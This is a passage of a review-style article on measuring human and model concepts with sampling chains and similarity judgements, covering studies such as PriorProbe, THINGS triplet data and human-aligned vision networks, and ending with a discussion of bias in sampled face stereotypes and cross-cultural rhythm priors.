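The compromise a chain settles on can still be useful. Choi and colleagues had models judge 64 claims at a time as true or false, then revise each judgement in light of the others. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 78% right this way, compared with 71% when it judged the claims one after another in random order. Revising seems to help the model use more of what it has learned, but better accuracy doesn't show that the model already had a consistent prior.

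### Skipping the chain

Researchers may not need a chain if they have access to a model's answer probabilities. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) ask questions that contain no evidence for any answer and estimate a prior from the probabilities the model gives to each option. This prior summarizes the model's preferences, and they don't assume that the model uses Bayes' rule. Because the method doesn't use a chain, it has no starting point that could distort the estimate.

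In one test, researchers gave three small Gemma and Llama models random letters and asked how far someone had shifted the alphabet to encode a message. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but every model's answers favoured some over others. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, possibly because the traditional Caesar cipher moves each letter by three places.

Other questions didn't contain enough information to say which of two people fit a description. The model could choose the person who matched a stereotype, choose the other person, or answer "unknown". The same Gemma model had similar overall bias scores for religion and disability, but it mostly answered "unknown" for religion and usually picked one of the two people for disability.

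People could answer the same questions, but each would give a single choice instead of a set of probabilities, so the resulting prior would describe a group rather than an individual.

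## Can human samples be used to change a model?

Researchers have often compared human samples with models, but few have used the samples to change a model. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a large language model or image model trained on samples from human chains. The closest large-scale work, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), adjusted a model using people's judgements of which of three items is the odd one out. The attempts that do use chains are smaller, and the most direct one personalises a network that recognises facial expressions.

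### One person's expectations about faces

A face that looks sad to one person may look neutral to another. In *PriorProbe*, Yan and colleagues treat part of this disagreement as a difference in priors, meaning that some people may expect sadness more often than others before they see any face. They sampled each participant's prior over seven categories (happy, surprised, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid and neutral) and used it to adjust the output of ResEmoteNet, a neural network that recognises facial expressions.

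Each chain alternates between two kinds of trial. In a face trial, the participant sees an emotion word and two faces, and picks the face that fits the word better. In a category trial, she sees that face and two emotion words, and picks the word that fits the face better. The next face trial uses that word. A chain might go from "sad" to a face with lowered eyes, from that face to "neutral", and from "neutral" to a new face. The generator controls expression separately from identity, so both faces in a trial show the same person.

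This resembles iterated learning, except that iterated learning needs a rule for how the computer produces the data. If the sad faces it produces don't match the participant's idea of a sad face, the chain may settle on something other than her prior. In *PriorProbe*, her own choices determine which faces go with each emotion.

ResEmoteNet acts as a gatekeeper in both kinds of trial, so the raw samples also reflect the network. Write P(e) for the participant's prior for emotion e, P(f|e) for the faces she has in mind for it, and R(e|f) for the probability that the network gives e when it sees face f. The chain then settles into

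π(f, e) ∝ P(e) P(f|e) R(e|f)

As with other gatekeepers, weighting each sample by 1/R(e|f) cancels the network's factor. Adding up the weights for each emotion and rescaling the totals to sum to 1 then gives an estimate of P(e), although a few samples with very small network probabilities can dominate it.

### Multiplying the network's output

To predict a participant's answer, the researchers multiply the network's probability for each emotion by her prior for it. The network's weights don't change, so one person's noisy answers can't damage what it has learned. Here is an example with invented numbers for an ambiguous face:

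| Emotion | Network | Her prior | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | .24 | .10 | .024 | .16 |
| Sad | .22 | .25 | .055 | .36 |
| Angry | .16 | .20 | .032 | .21 |
| Afraid | .12 | .10 | .012 | .08 |
| Surprised | .10 | .10 | .010 | .07 |
| Disgusted | .09 | .05 | .0045 | .03 |
| Happy | .07 | .20 | .014 | .09 |

The network alone would predict "neutral", but her prior changes the prediction to "sad". The same prior makes almost no difference on a clear face. If the network gave "happy" .94 and every other emotion .01, the adjusted probability of "happy" would be .96.

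The multiplication isn't quite Bayes' rule, because the network's output already reflects how common each emotion was in its training photographs. Bayes' rule would combine her prior with the probability of the face given each emotion. If the photographs included twice as many happy faces as sad ones, the product would favour "happy" over "sad" by an extra factor of two for every participant. Dividing the network's output by the training proportions would correct this.

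### Would a simple tally do as well?

Fifty-five people completed 1,000 trials each, divided among seven chains that started from different emotions. They then labelled 65 photographs of celebrities and rated their confidence in each answer. ResEmoteNet alone predicted 23.9% of their labels, while guessing would predict 14.3%. With each person's own prior, it predicted 37.1%, or about nine more labels per person. Predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people.

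Yan and colleagues also tried the average prior of all participants and a prior based on how often each emotion occurs in 51,216 labelled photographs. Both helped less than the individual priors. The correlation between the model's confidence and people's own ratings rose from .12 to .17 but remained weak.

The priors reduced accuracy little or not at all on a standard test of 3,589 photographs, where the adjusted network got 76.93% of the labels right on average. The unadjusted network's published accuracy is 77.88%. If it was that accurate here, the priors lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, or 34 photographs.

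A prior used without the network predicts the same emotion for every face. Even so, the individual priors alone beat ResEmoteNet on the 65 photographs, and the researchers describe their performance as comparable to the combined model's. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing which answer each person tends to give when a face is unclear.

A tally might be a much faster way to reveal this. Suppose someone labels 30 ambiguous faces and tends to answer "neutral" 40% of the time and each of the other six emotions 10% of the time. "Neutral" will be the most common answer in more than nine out of ten such tallies. The study didn't include this comparison, but researchers could make it with the existing data by tallying half of each person's 65 answers and using the result to predict the other half.

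A tally depends on which faces people see. If most of the 30 faces look slightly sad, even someone with no expectation of sadness will often answer "sad". *PriorProbe* tries to separate the expectation from how the faces look, so its estimates should transfer better to a new set of faces. Testing both methods on photographs with a different mix of emotions would show whether this advantage is worth the extra 970 trials.

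The choice of test faces also affects the size of the gain. The researchers used only photographs for which the network gave every emotion a probability below .25. On such a face, the six emotions below the top one share more than .75, so the second most probable has more than .125 and the top emotion is less than twice as probable. A prior that favours the second emotion over the top one by two to one will therefore always reverse their order. The gain of 13 percentage points applies to these faces, and we would need to know how often they occur to estimate the benefit in ordinary use.

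These were also faces that confused the network, and people may have found some of them easy. If nearly everyone saw one as happy, correcting the network wouldn't require an individual prior. We also don't know how much improvement is still possible, because nobody labelled the same face twice. If people repeated their answers only half the time, even a perfect model could predict at most about 71% of those answers.

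### Training agents on sampled boards

In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues made training tasks from four-by-four boards that people had coloured to fit a simple rule. The 272 participants made 24,000 choices across 100 chains of 15 passes each, producing 1,500 samples.

The researchers used the boards as levels of a game. An agent starts with one red tile showing and uncovers the others one at a time. It gains a point for each red tile and loses one for each tile of the other colour, and the game ends when it has found all the red ones. An agent biased toward simple patterns should do well, because two red tiles in a row suggest where a third might be. The agent was a small neural network with a memory of its earlier moves. The researchers trained it on a million games and tested it on boards it hadn't seen.

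They also needed boards with similar statistics that didn't come from people. They trained another network to predict a hidden tile from the other 15 on the human boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then used this network to run chains from random boards. These control boards had 7.4 red tiles on average, compared with 8.4 on the human boards.

People's choices determine where the chains settle, so a network that reproduced those choices perfectly would have produced the human distribution. The control boards differ because the network copied the choices imperfectly, perhaps mainly on the random boards at the start of the chains, which looked unlike its training examples. The control boards are a useful contrast, but some of their oddities may come from this particular network.

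People played better on the human boards than on the control boards, while the agent played better on the control boards, even though it had practised only on human boards. Training on human samples was therefore not enough to give it the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. We can't tell from this experiment whether the samples helped at all, because there was no otherwise identical agent that practised on different boards.

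### What made the agents more human-like?

The researchers then gave the agents an extra task during training. While playing, an agent also had to predict a summary of the hidden board, and the training penalised its prediction errors as well as its poor moves:

total loss = game loss + c × prediction error

Here c is the weight given to the extra task. For one kind of summary, new participants described the 500 most frequent boards in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. Each board had 9 to 12 descriptions, and a language model turned each description into a list of 768 numbers for the agent to predict.

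Other summaries came from DreamCoder, a system that writes programs. In this case, the programs drew each board by moving a pen. One version could use only basic commands such as "move" and "turn left". A second version could also save useful sequences in a library and reuse them as single commands. One saved sequence drew a U shape, which people also mentioned in their descriptions.

The researchers trained each kind of agent 15 times and compared its play on the two sets of boards:

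| What the agent predicted | Boards it played better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Control |
| The board itself | No clear difference |
| Computer-written lists of red tiles | Control |
| Human descriptions | Human |
| Programs without a library | No clear difference |
| Programs with a library | Human |

The computer-written lists gave the row and column of every red tile, so they contained everything needed to reproduce a board. They didn't make the agent more human-like, so neither an extra task nor complete information can explain the effect of the human descriptions. Kumar and colleagues attribute that effect to abstraction. People often describe several tiles with one phrase, just as the library replaces several commands with one.

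The result with programs also helps to separate the effect of the samples from the effect of the language. DreamCoder never saw the human descriptions, so it must have built its library from the boards and the drawing commands that the researchers had chosen. The sampled boards evidently contained useful information about human expectations that the agent hadn't learned from ordinary training, and either human language or a program that looked for reusable parts could transfer it. Training the agent to predict summaries from a generic network, which had only learned to fill in hidden tiles, improved play on both sets of boards but didn't produce the human pattern.

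"More human-like" has a narrow meaning here. The agent trained with human descriptions played better than the original agent on the human boards and worse on the control boards, and the researchers count both changes as signs of success. Someone who only wanted a good player might prefer an agent that did well on both kinds of board.

### Voices for robots and names for shapes

Samples can also determine how people use a model without changing the model. In *Giving Robots a Voice*, van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2024) had 803 people adjust a speech generator to match pictures of 175 robots. Eight sliders controlled the speaker's voice, the speed and effects such as a metallic echo. At each step, five people set one slider, and the computer passed on their median setting, or the most popular choice if the slider controlled the type of effect. Each robot went through 15 or 16 steps, for a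 total of about 78 responses per robot.

The researchers then used these voices for other robots. People rated pictures of the robots on 40 qualities, such as "friendly" and "mechanical", and the computer gave each robot the voice of the robot whose ratings were most similar to its own. When 94 new people judged the results, these matched voices scored only slightly below the robots' own voices and far above random ones.

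This is a practical success, but borrowing a voice doesn't necessarily save effort. The pictures received about 7.5 ratings per quality, or 300 per robot, which is nearly four times as many responses as a new chain would take. An engineer working alone could give just 40 ratings, one per quality, but they would be less reliable. The chains were also designed to find one good voice per robot, so the medians are weak evidence of the range of voices people would accept.

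In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), people's responses changed a small model during the experiment. Each of 69 people worked with a computer agent to sort ten coloured shapes into up to three categories. The person saw each shape's size and the angle of its notch, but in grey, while the agent received only its colour values. They took turns proposing a name (A, B or C) for a shape, and the other partner accepted or rejected it. After 200 exchanges, the researchers compared the agent's names with those a statistical model would give with both partners' information.

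On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect agreement, agents that accepted names by a Metropolis–Hastings rule scored .77, those that always accepted scored .72, and those that always refused scored .47. The difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the sampling rule works better than always accepting. The agents' private groupings of the shapes hardly differed between the three conditions, so people's responses affected the names the agents used more than how they grouped the shapes.

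### Training on the choices themselves

Other methods exist only in theory or in simulations. One would treat the choices in a chain as preference data, which developers already use to train language models. In each MCMCP trial, a person chooses between two stimuli, and *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* points out that Barker's rule is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preference data. Every choice, including those made before the chain settles, could therefore help a model learn how strongly each stimulus fits the word.

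*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that training on a person's preferences can recover their distribution if the model assumes the rule they actually use to choose. It also uses a language model to show how the method fails when the data come from two people with conflicting preferences and the model treats them as one person. Shared chains have the same problem.

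Training a model on the stimuli people choose, and nothing else, would teach it the wrong distribution. Suppose people compare red, pink and green strawberries, with concept probabilities of .6, .3 and .1, and the computer shows every pair equally often. People would choose red in 51% of trials, pink in 36% and green in 13%, so a model that matched these percentages would learn too vague a concept.

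Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how much to sharpen the winners' distribution at each point to recover the original one. Their method learned complex distributions from hundreds to thousands of comparisons, but all of the experts were simulated. It also assumes that researchers know how noisy the choices are, which amounts to knowing γ. With real people, a wrong γ would make the learned concept too narrow or too broad.

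Another proposal lets a person filter a generator's output before a model trains on it. Unni and Kaski (2026), in *Human-Machine Collaboration on Generative Meta-Learning*, show that the accepted examples follow the product of the generator's distribution and the person's, much as with a gatekeeper. They suggest adjusting the generator so this product matches the target. If the target is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 and the person's acceptance follows one with a standard deviation of 10, the generator needs a standard deviation of about 13. Their experiments used simulated experts and were mainly on simulated vibrations.

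Repeated filtering would be risky. Suppose a generator starts by producing red, pink and green strawberries equally often, people accept each colour in proportion to its concept probability, and the generator then trains on what they accepted. The generator matches the concept after one round, but after five rounds 97% of its strawberries are red.

### How many human trials would it take?

The four direct attempts used very different amounts of human effort:

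| Study | Human responses | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 1,000 trials per person | Seven multipliers on a network's output |
| Kumar and colleagues | 24,000 tile choices, plus 4,500 to 6,000 descriptions | The weights of a small agent |
| van Rijn and colleagues | About 13,650 slider settings | Voice settings for 175 robots |
| Okumura and colleagues | 200 exchanges per person | Mainly the names a small model used |

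Adjusting outputs takes fairly little effort because the researcher estimates only a few numbers. But Yan and colleagues consider a 90-minute experiment too long for everyday judgements and recommend the method for critical decisions.

Selecting between existing models could require even less human data. Suppose that when two models disagree about which of two pictures better fits "strawberry", people agree with one of the models 60% of the time. About 200 such choices would usually be enough to show that this isn't chance. The choices needn't come from settled chains, and comparing which picture each model ranks higher doesn't require an estimate of γ. But selection can only find the better of the available models, and both may be poor.

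Training a model on human samples is the most demanding way to change it. In the fruit experiment, people made 87 choices for every independent sample of an apple. At that rate, 500 independent samples of one concept would take 43,500 choices, or about 60 hours at five seconds each. Sliders might reduce this considerably. The training data would also include any errors in the samples, and the samples Peterson and colleagues collected were too poor to be used to sort most photographs correctly.

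Covering a whole vocabulary would be a much larger project. At 20,000 choices per word, the number Cherep and colleagues used for each model, 1,000 words would take people nearly 28,000 hours. They would need far fewer hours if training on some words also brought a model closer to people on others. Researchers could test this by collecting samples for 20 colour words, training a model on ten of them and checking whether its distributions for the other ten improve.

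## What do similarity judgements show that sampling does not, and the reverse?

Most researchers who compare models with people use similarity judgements rather than chains. They ask people how alike things are and check whether the model's similarities match. These judgements show how strawberries relate to lemons, fire engines and everything else in the set, whereas a chain for "strawberry" shows which stimuli fit the word.

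### From odd ones out to a map

The simplest way to collect similarity judgements is to have people rate pairs of objects, for example from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). But people may use the scale differently, so that one person's 6 means the same as another's 8. The triplet task avoids this by showing people three objects and asking them to pick the odd one out. If the objects are a strawberry, a lemon and a fire engine, someone who picks the fire engine has judged the strawberry and the lemon to be the most similar pair.

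*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million of these choices, made by 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. Covering every possible triplet would take 1.06 billion choices, so researchers need a way to predict the rest.

They do this by fitting an embedding, which gives each object a list of numbers. SPoSE, the method introduced in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), allows no negative numbers, so each number can stand for how much of some quality an object has. To get the similarity S of two objects, the computer multiplies their numbers on each dimension and adds up the results. The probability that people find i and j the most similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is then

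P(k is odd) = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose there are only two dimensions:

| Object | Fruit | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 1.4 | 1 |
| Lemon | 1.4 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1 |

The similarity is 1.96 for strawberry and lemon, 1 for strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for lemon and fire engine. The formula predicts that people will pick the fire engine as the odd one out 66% of the time, the lemon 25% and the strawberry 9%.

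The computer starts with random numbers and no information about fruit or redness, then adjusts the numbers to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. A penalty pushes numbers that don't help towards zero. Researchers then name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. Hebart and colleagues found 66 dimensions, such as "colourful" and "animal-related". An earlier analysis of 1.46 million choices found 49 and predicted new choices about equally well, so the exact number doesn't mean much.

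The formula has the same form as the choice rule for sliders, and here too the choices can't be used to work out how consistently people choose. The order of the similarities is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

In representational similarity analysis, researchers make one table of how similar each pair of objects is for people and another for a model, then correlate the two, often by rank. If people's similarities for three pairs are .8, .3 and .1, a model with .9, .7 and .6 has a rank correlation of 1 with them because the order is the same. A model with .6, .9 and .1 swaps the top two pairs, so its rank correlation is .5.

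Only the similarity tables have to correspond, so they can come from very different sources. *Representational maps in the brain* describes a well-known comparison of human brain scans with recordings from single cells in monkeys that saw the same images. The comparison did not require matching individual cells to parts of the scan.

### Words as a substitute for ratings

People can feasibly rate every pair of 120 images (7,140 pairs), but not every pair of 50,000 (about 1.25 billion). Two studies in 2022 tested whether verbal descriptions could replace most of the ratings, since each image needs only a few descriptions no matter how many images are in the set.

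In *Predicting Human Similarity Judgments Using Large Language Models* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022), 328 people described pictures of animals, fruit, furniture and other things, with about 15 descriptions per picture. BERT, an early language model, turned the descriptions into numbers. The researchers weighted these numbers to fit some of the human similarity ratings, then predicted the ratings for other pictures. The descriptions explained 46% of the variation in ratings, short labels such as "leopard" explained 63%, and both together explained 66%. An image network explained 49%. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore came from knowing what the object was, and the fuller descriptions added little.

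*Words are all you need?* (Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 611 networks and to sounds and videos. Human words were a good substitute for human ratings. For videos, similarities based on tags that people had written and checked correlated with the ratings at .74, compared with .65 for the best video network. Captions written by image networks of the time were not yet a good substitute for human words, with a correlation of only .29 on pictures.

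### Training on odd ones out

The most ambitious use of similarity judgements so far is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the observation that image networks recognise fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, but often miss broad ones. One network placed lizards close to some plants because of similar texture, colour or background.

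The 4.70 million human choices cover just one photograph of each object, which is very little for training a large network. The researchers therefore used them to train a teacher, which then labelled many more images:

1. They took SigLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and learned a transformation of its numbers that made its odd-one-out choices more like people's.
2. A single choice doesn't show whether it was easy or close. They therefore used *VICE* (2022), a relative of SPoSE that also estimates uncertainty, to work out how likely people were to give each answer, and trained the teacher to match these probabilities.
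3. They sorted over a million images from the ImageNet collection into 500 clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each answer.
4. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The transformation raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, and no model can score above about 66.7% because people disagree with one another. The transformation therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between the teacher's original score and that limit.

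To test the other networks, the researchers collected new choices from 473 people. On triplets of images from three very different categories, the networks agreed with the majority choice 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% after. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The networks can exceed this figure because they predict what most people will choose, while each person also has some unusual opinions. On triplets from a single category, where the differences are subtle, the trained networks reached 59% to 63%, below the human figure of 66%.

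The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most .18 to about .5. Some of the other gains look larger than they are. In one task where people arrange pictures on a screen, a network's correlation with people rose more than 14-fold, so it must have started below .07.

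Training the networks to match people more closely also usually helped with tasks unrelated to similarity. When the networks learned categories from one labelled image per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs chosen because networks misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The ten million labels came from the teacher, so the other networks will have copied its mistakes. The tests with new people and new images make it unlikely that the networks learned only those mistakes. In a further test, when a trained network disagreed with one that lacked the human alignment, every participant sided more often with the trained one.

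### Similar in what respect?

Whether a horse cart seems more like a dog or a canoe depends on whether we are thinking about animals or vehicles. In the triplet task, the third object partly sets this context, and random triplets average over many contexts. Instructions can also set it. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where they are found, and each group's choices produced a different model of similarity.

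In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) let a network adjust its similarities to the context. In the earlier example, a picture of a red door might triple the weight of redness. This would raise the similarity of the strawberry and the fire engine from 1 to 3, and the chance that the lemon is the odd one out from 25% to 71%. The researchers used about a million trials to train a network to choose such weights from a context picture. When the context was a deer, the network grouped the horse cart with the dog and left out the canoe, as people had.

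| Network | Original | General adjustment | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after Muttenthaler and colleagues' training | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |

Context added 7 to 10 percentage points for all six networks that Born and colleagues tried, but part of this gain comes from how they made the trials. The original participants had picked the two pictures most similar to the deer out of eight, and Born and colleagues counted an unpicked picture as the odd one out. A network that isn't given the deer therefore lacks information that determined the right answer. The result still shows that one fixed set of similarities, even a human-aligned one, can't reproduce judgements that change with the context.

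Chains mostly avoid this problem, because the word and the sliders tell participants what to judge.

### Which language models have human-like similarities?

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 open models questions such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 objects. The researchers fitted a map to its answers, rotated, shifted and resized the map to match the human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the human map it explained. They then estimated how each feature of a model was related to this score when the others stayed the same:

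| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | +.130 |
| Wider internal (MLP) layers | +.049 |
| Longer lists of numbers for each word | +.048 |
| Longer maximum input | +.042 |
| More attention heads | −.045 |
| Training on images as well as text | −.102 |

Training to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of how closely a model's similarity judgements matched people's. The instruction-trained model that Choi and colleagues tested was worse at giving random numbers, so the same training could also make a model's samples less like people's. However, a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may do badly just because it doesn't answer the question properly. The similarity study is also correlational and included few models trained on images.

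Some open models matched people's similarity judgements better than GPT-5.4 did, although they scored much lower on a general reasoning test. General ability evidently doesn't guarantee human-like judgements of similarity.

The human data can also be too weak to grade a model. *Aligned Machine* asked 115 people which of two pairs was more similar, using words, images or a mixture. Text-only models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the word comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. But when exactly two people answered the same comparison, which happened for 161 comparisons of all kinds, they agreed only 53% of the time. Many of the pairs came from shuffled word lists, so the comparisons may often have had no good answer.

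### Rotating every colour by 40 degrees

Suppose a model has learned the colours of words perfectly, except that every hue is 40 degrees too far round the colour wheel:

| Word | Human hue | Model's hue | Model's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 355 | 35 | orange |
| Lemon | 55 | 95 | yellowish green |
| Grass | 110 | 150 | bluish green |
| Lavender | 260 | 300 | magenta |

The model gets every word's colour wrong, but the distances between its colours are exactly the same as for people. Strawberry and lemon are 60 degrees apart in hue, strawberry and lavender are 95 degrees apart, and the other four pairs also match. The model therefore always gives the human answer when asked which of three words has the most different colour, and it scores a perfect 1 on representational similarity analysis.

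A chain would reveal the mistake almost at once, because the model would steer "strawberry" towards orange. Asking the model to rate some colours would reveal it too. Both methods connect the word to stimuli, while the similarity test connects words only to one another.

Training on the same similarities couldn't repair the model either, because it already answers every triplet correctly. A more ordinary version of this error occurs when software swaps the red and blue values in an image. The distance between any two colours, measured in RGB values, stays the same, but red strawberries appear blue.

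Ignoring rotations is often sensible because the numbers inside a network have no agreed meaning, and two networks can store the same knowledge in differently rotated form. Studdiford and colleagues remove rotation for this reason before they score a model. Ignoring rotation is a problem only when we take a high score as evidence that the model's words refer to the right things.

Similarity judgements can catch the error if the set includes stimuli as well as words. Given the word "strawberry", a red patch and an orange patch, people might pick the orange patch as the odd one out, while the rotated model would pick the red one. *Aligned Machine* mixes words and images, though not to test for rotations.

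### When the samples match but the relations don't

Similarity judgements can reveal differences between a model and people that no number of colour samples would show. Suppose a model's chains for "lemon", "canary" and "strawberry" produce exactly the same colours as people's chains, with nearly identical yellows for lemon and canary. Most people asked for the odd one out would probably pick the canary, because the others are fruit, but a model that had learned only the colours would pick the strawberry.

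Samples do show some relations between concepts. A model that matches people's whole distribution for each word also matches how much those distributions overlap, as with the cat and dog figures. However, this applies only to relations within the stimulus space. Chains of realistic pictures would show that a canary has feathers, but not how much feathers matter, compared with colour, when people decide what a canary is like.

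So matching samples guarantee matching overlaps in that space, but matching similarities don't guarantee that either system has the right samples.

### Cost and coverage

THINGS has about 2,500 choices per object. *Core dimensions of human material perception* used over 1.8 million choices for 600 photographs of materials, or about 3,000 per photograph. Smaller sets need far fewer answers in total. Studdiford and colleagues estimated that they needed about 26,900 for their 128 objects, or 210 per object.

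Sampling doesn't always need more data than similarity judgements. It took 150 slider settings per word in the colour experiment by Harrison and colleagues, and 20,000 choices per word in the picture experiments with vision-language models. Similarity judgements have an advantage when there are many concepts. Each choice gives information about three objects at once, whereas a sampling chain for "lemon" gives no information about "canary". The embedding can also predict comparisons that nobody made.

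The two methods also leave different gaps. THINGS uses one photograph per object, so it can't show which other images people would accept as strawberries. With more birds in the set, finer differences between birds could affect the dimensions. A chain can find strawberries the researcher never thought of, but only ones its sliders or generator can produce. Steering the stimuli can expose differences between networks and people that ordinary photographs may hide. In *MAME*, a method that uses people's responses to explore changes to images, networks matched people well on high-level features but not on low-level ones.

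Triplets are easier to use in training than chains. Any network that turns inputs into lists of numbers can be adjusted to make people's choices more probable. Every choice can be used, even if only one person has answered each triplet, whereas researchers normally discard the early samples of a chain. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* uses dimensions that SPoSE has already extracted from triplet choices. But a chain may be better for measuring a single person's expectations, as in *PriorProbe*. The 12,340 people in THINGS made about 380 triplet choices each, far too few to map 1,854 objects for any one person.

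### Using both

The choice depends on what we want to know about the model:

| Question | Human reference |
|---|---|
| Does it give strawberries the right colours? | Samples |
| Which unusual strawberries does it accept? | Samples |
| Does it group animals, tools and food as people do? | Similarity judgements |
| Will its search results seem related to the query? | Similarity judgements, with queries and results in the set |
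| Can it replace people in a study of what words mean? | Both |

For a small set of concepts, combining similarity judgements with sampling takes few responses. Eight colour words make 56 triplets, so ten answers to each would take 560 choices. Adding 150 slider settings per word would bring the total to 1,760 responses, though measuring the spread would require longer chains.

Each method can also improve the other. Chains can supply the items for a similarity test, as when Huang and colleagues compared tones from their chains. Similarity judgements can show how serious an error is. If people had judged the similarity of the colours in the GPT-4 study, the researchers could have penalised near misses less than the Hellinger distance does.

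An obvious way to combine the two methods is to use triplets to adjust the model during training and chains to test it afterwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues have shown that triplets can improve a network on a large scale. Running chains for a few dozen words with both people and the trained model would then show whether the model's concepts had also moved towards the right stimuli. Chains would be a more independent test than another set of triplets, which would miss the same kinds of error as the training data.

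## Whose concepts are sampled, and should a model match them?

In one of the face experiments by Harrison and colleagues, all three chains that Americans steered towards "intelligent" ended on a white man. A model trained to match these samples would agree more with people but be worse at judging job applicants.

Leger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the roles of shape prototypicality and sexual dimorphism*, note that how trustworthy a face looks predicts economic exchange and criminal sentencing decisions. In their own study, people rated faces with more distinctive shapes as less trustworthy, so a model that matched those ratings would also rate people as less trustworthy for looking unusual. We also can't rely on people to doubt their impressions. According to *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, the more people trust their intuition, the more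 strongly they believe that faces reveal character and the more confident they are in their judgements of faces.

### A warning about training data

Harrison and colleagues advise against using GSP to make machine-learning training data or fine-tune a model unless the researcher makes it absolutely clear that the purpose is to study human stereotypes, not objective truths. They add that this kind of research has a regrettable history in physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces.

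NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, had asked for a warning of this sort. Its *Gibbs Sampling with People Meta Review* (2020) describes the faces as overwhelmingly white and the "intelligent" faces as men, and summarises three conflicting ethics reviews. One reviewer thought the paper had addressed the problem sufficiently. Another feared that practitioners would build datasets or generative models that strongly encode the participants' biases, and wanted the paper to include a warning about this. The third recommended rejection, partly because the paper didn't explain how to prevent harm or how such work could benefit marginalised people.

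The conference accepted the paper on four conditions. The researchers had to explain what the method is for, make clear that the samples describe the participants and not the people pictured, discuss how the method should not be used, and respond to the reviewers' other suggestions. One suggestion was to work out how much of the bias came from the participants and how much from the generator's training photographs. The published paper measures several biases in the generator's faces but doesn't separate these two sources.

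Read literally, the advice covers every use of GSP in training, which seems too broad. Someone who adjusts a model's idea of "lavender" isn't studying a stereotype, and there is no objective truth about lavender apart from how people use the word. Van Rijn, one of the researchers who gave the advice, later used GSP to choose voices for robots. *VoiceMe* (2022) applied the same method to human faces, with three people setting each slider to make a synthetic voice fit a face. Robots have no natural voice to misrepresent, but strangers' guesses about a person's real voice may rest on stereotypes about age or build.

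### Would other people choose other faces?

To see whether the faces depended on who took part, Harrison and colleagues repeated the experiment with 269 people from any country, about half of them Indian and 40% American. For "intelligent", the final faces now included a woman and a man who wasn't white. Only this group's chains ended on a man for "attractive".

The researchers call these differences suggestive, and three chains per word are too few to support a stronger claim. If the third "intelligent" face was a white man, four of the six final faces were white men. Splitting the six faces at random into two groups of three would put the other two faces in the international group one time in five. The comparison also understates any real difference between countries, because so many of the international participants were American.

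In another experiment, 332 Americans adjusted a face to show the person they would most like to date, with men and women on separate chains. As expected, most chains moved towards the opposite gender. This is a useful check that the method can detect a difference between groups, which a shared chain would have blurred.

### Tapping rhythms in 15 countries

The best evidence on how much samples depend on the group tested comes from music. In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) tested 923 people in 39 groups, including Malian dancers, Uruguayan drummers, Tsimane' villagers in Bolivia, and students in several countries. All but 131 took part in person.

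Each participant tapped along to a repeating two-second pattern of three clicks. For the first pattern, a computer chose the three intervals at random. It then averaged the participant's taps and played the result back as the next pattern. After five rounds, the rhythm had drifted towards one the participant found natural. This is a form of serial reproduction, so if people combine what they hear with what they expect, the final rhythms estimate their prior. Each chain of five rounds came from one person, and the researchers pooled the final rhythms of each group.

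In all 39 groups, the rhythms gathered near simple ratios. Every group had peaks at 1:1:1 (three equal intervals) and 1:1:2 (two short intervals and one twice as long). Other peaks depended on the group:

| Rhythm | Intervals in milliseconds | Groups in which it was especially strong |
|---|---|---|
| 3:3:2 | 750, 750, 500 | Musicians and dancers in African and Afro-diasporic traditions |
| 2:2:3 | 571, 571, 857 | Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana |
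| 7:2:3 | 1,167, 333, 500 | The three groups from Mali |

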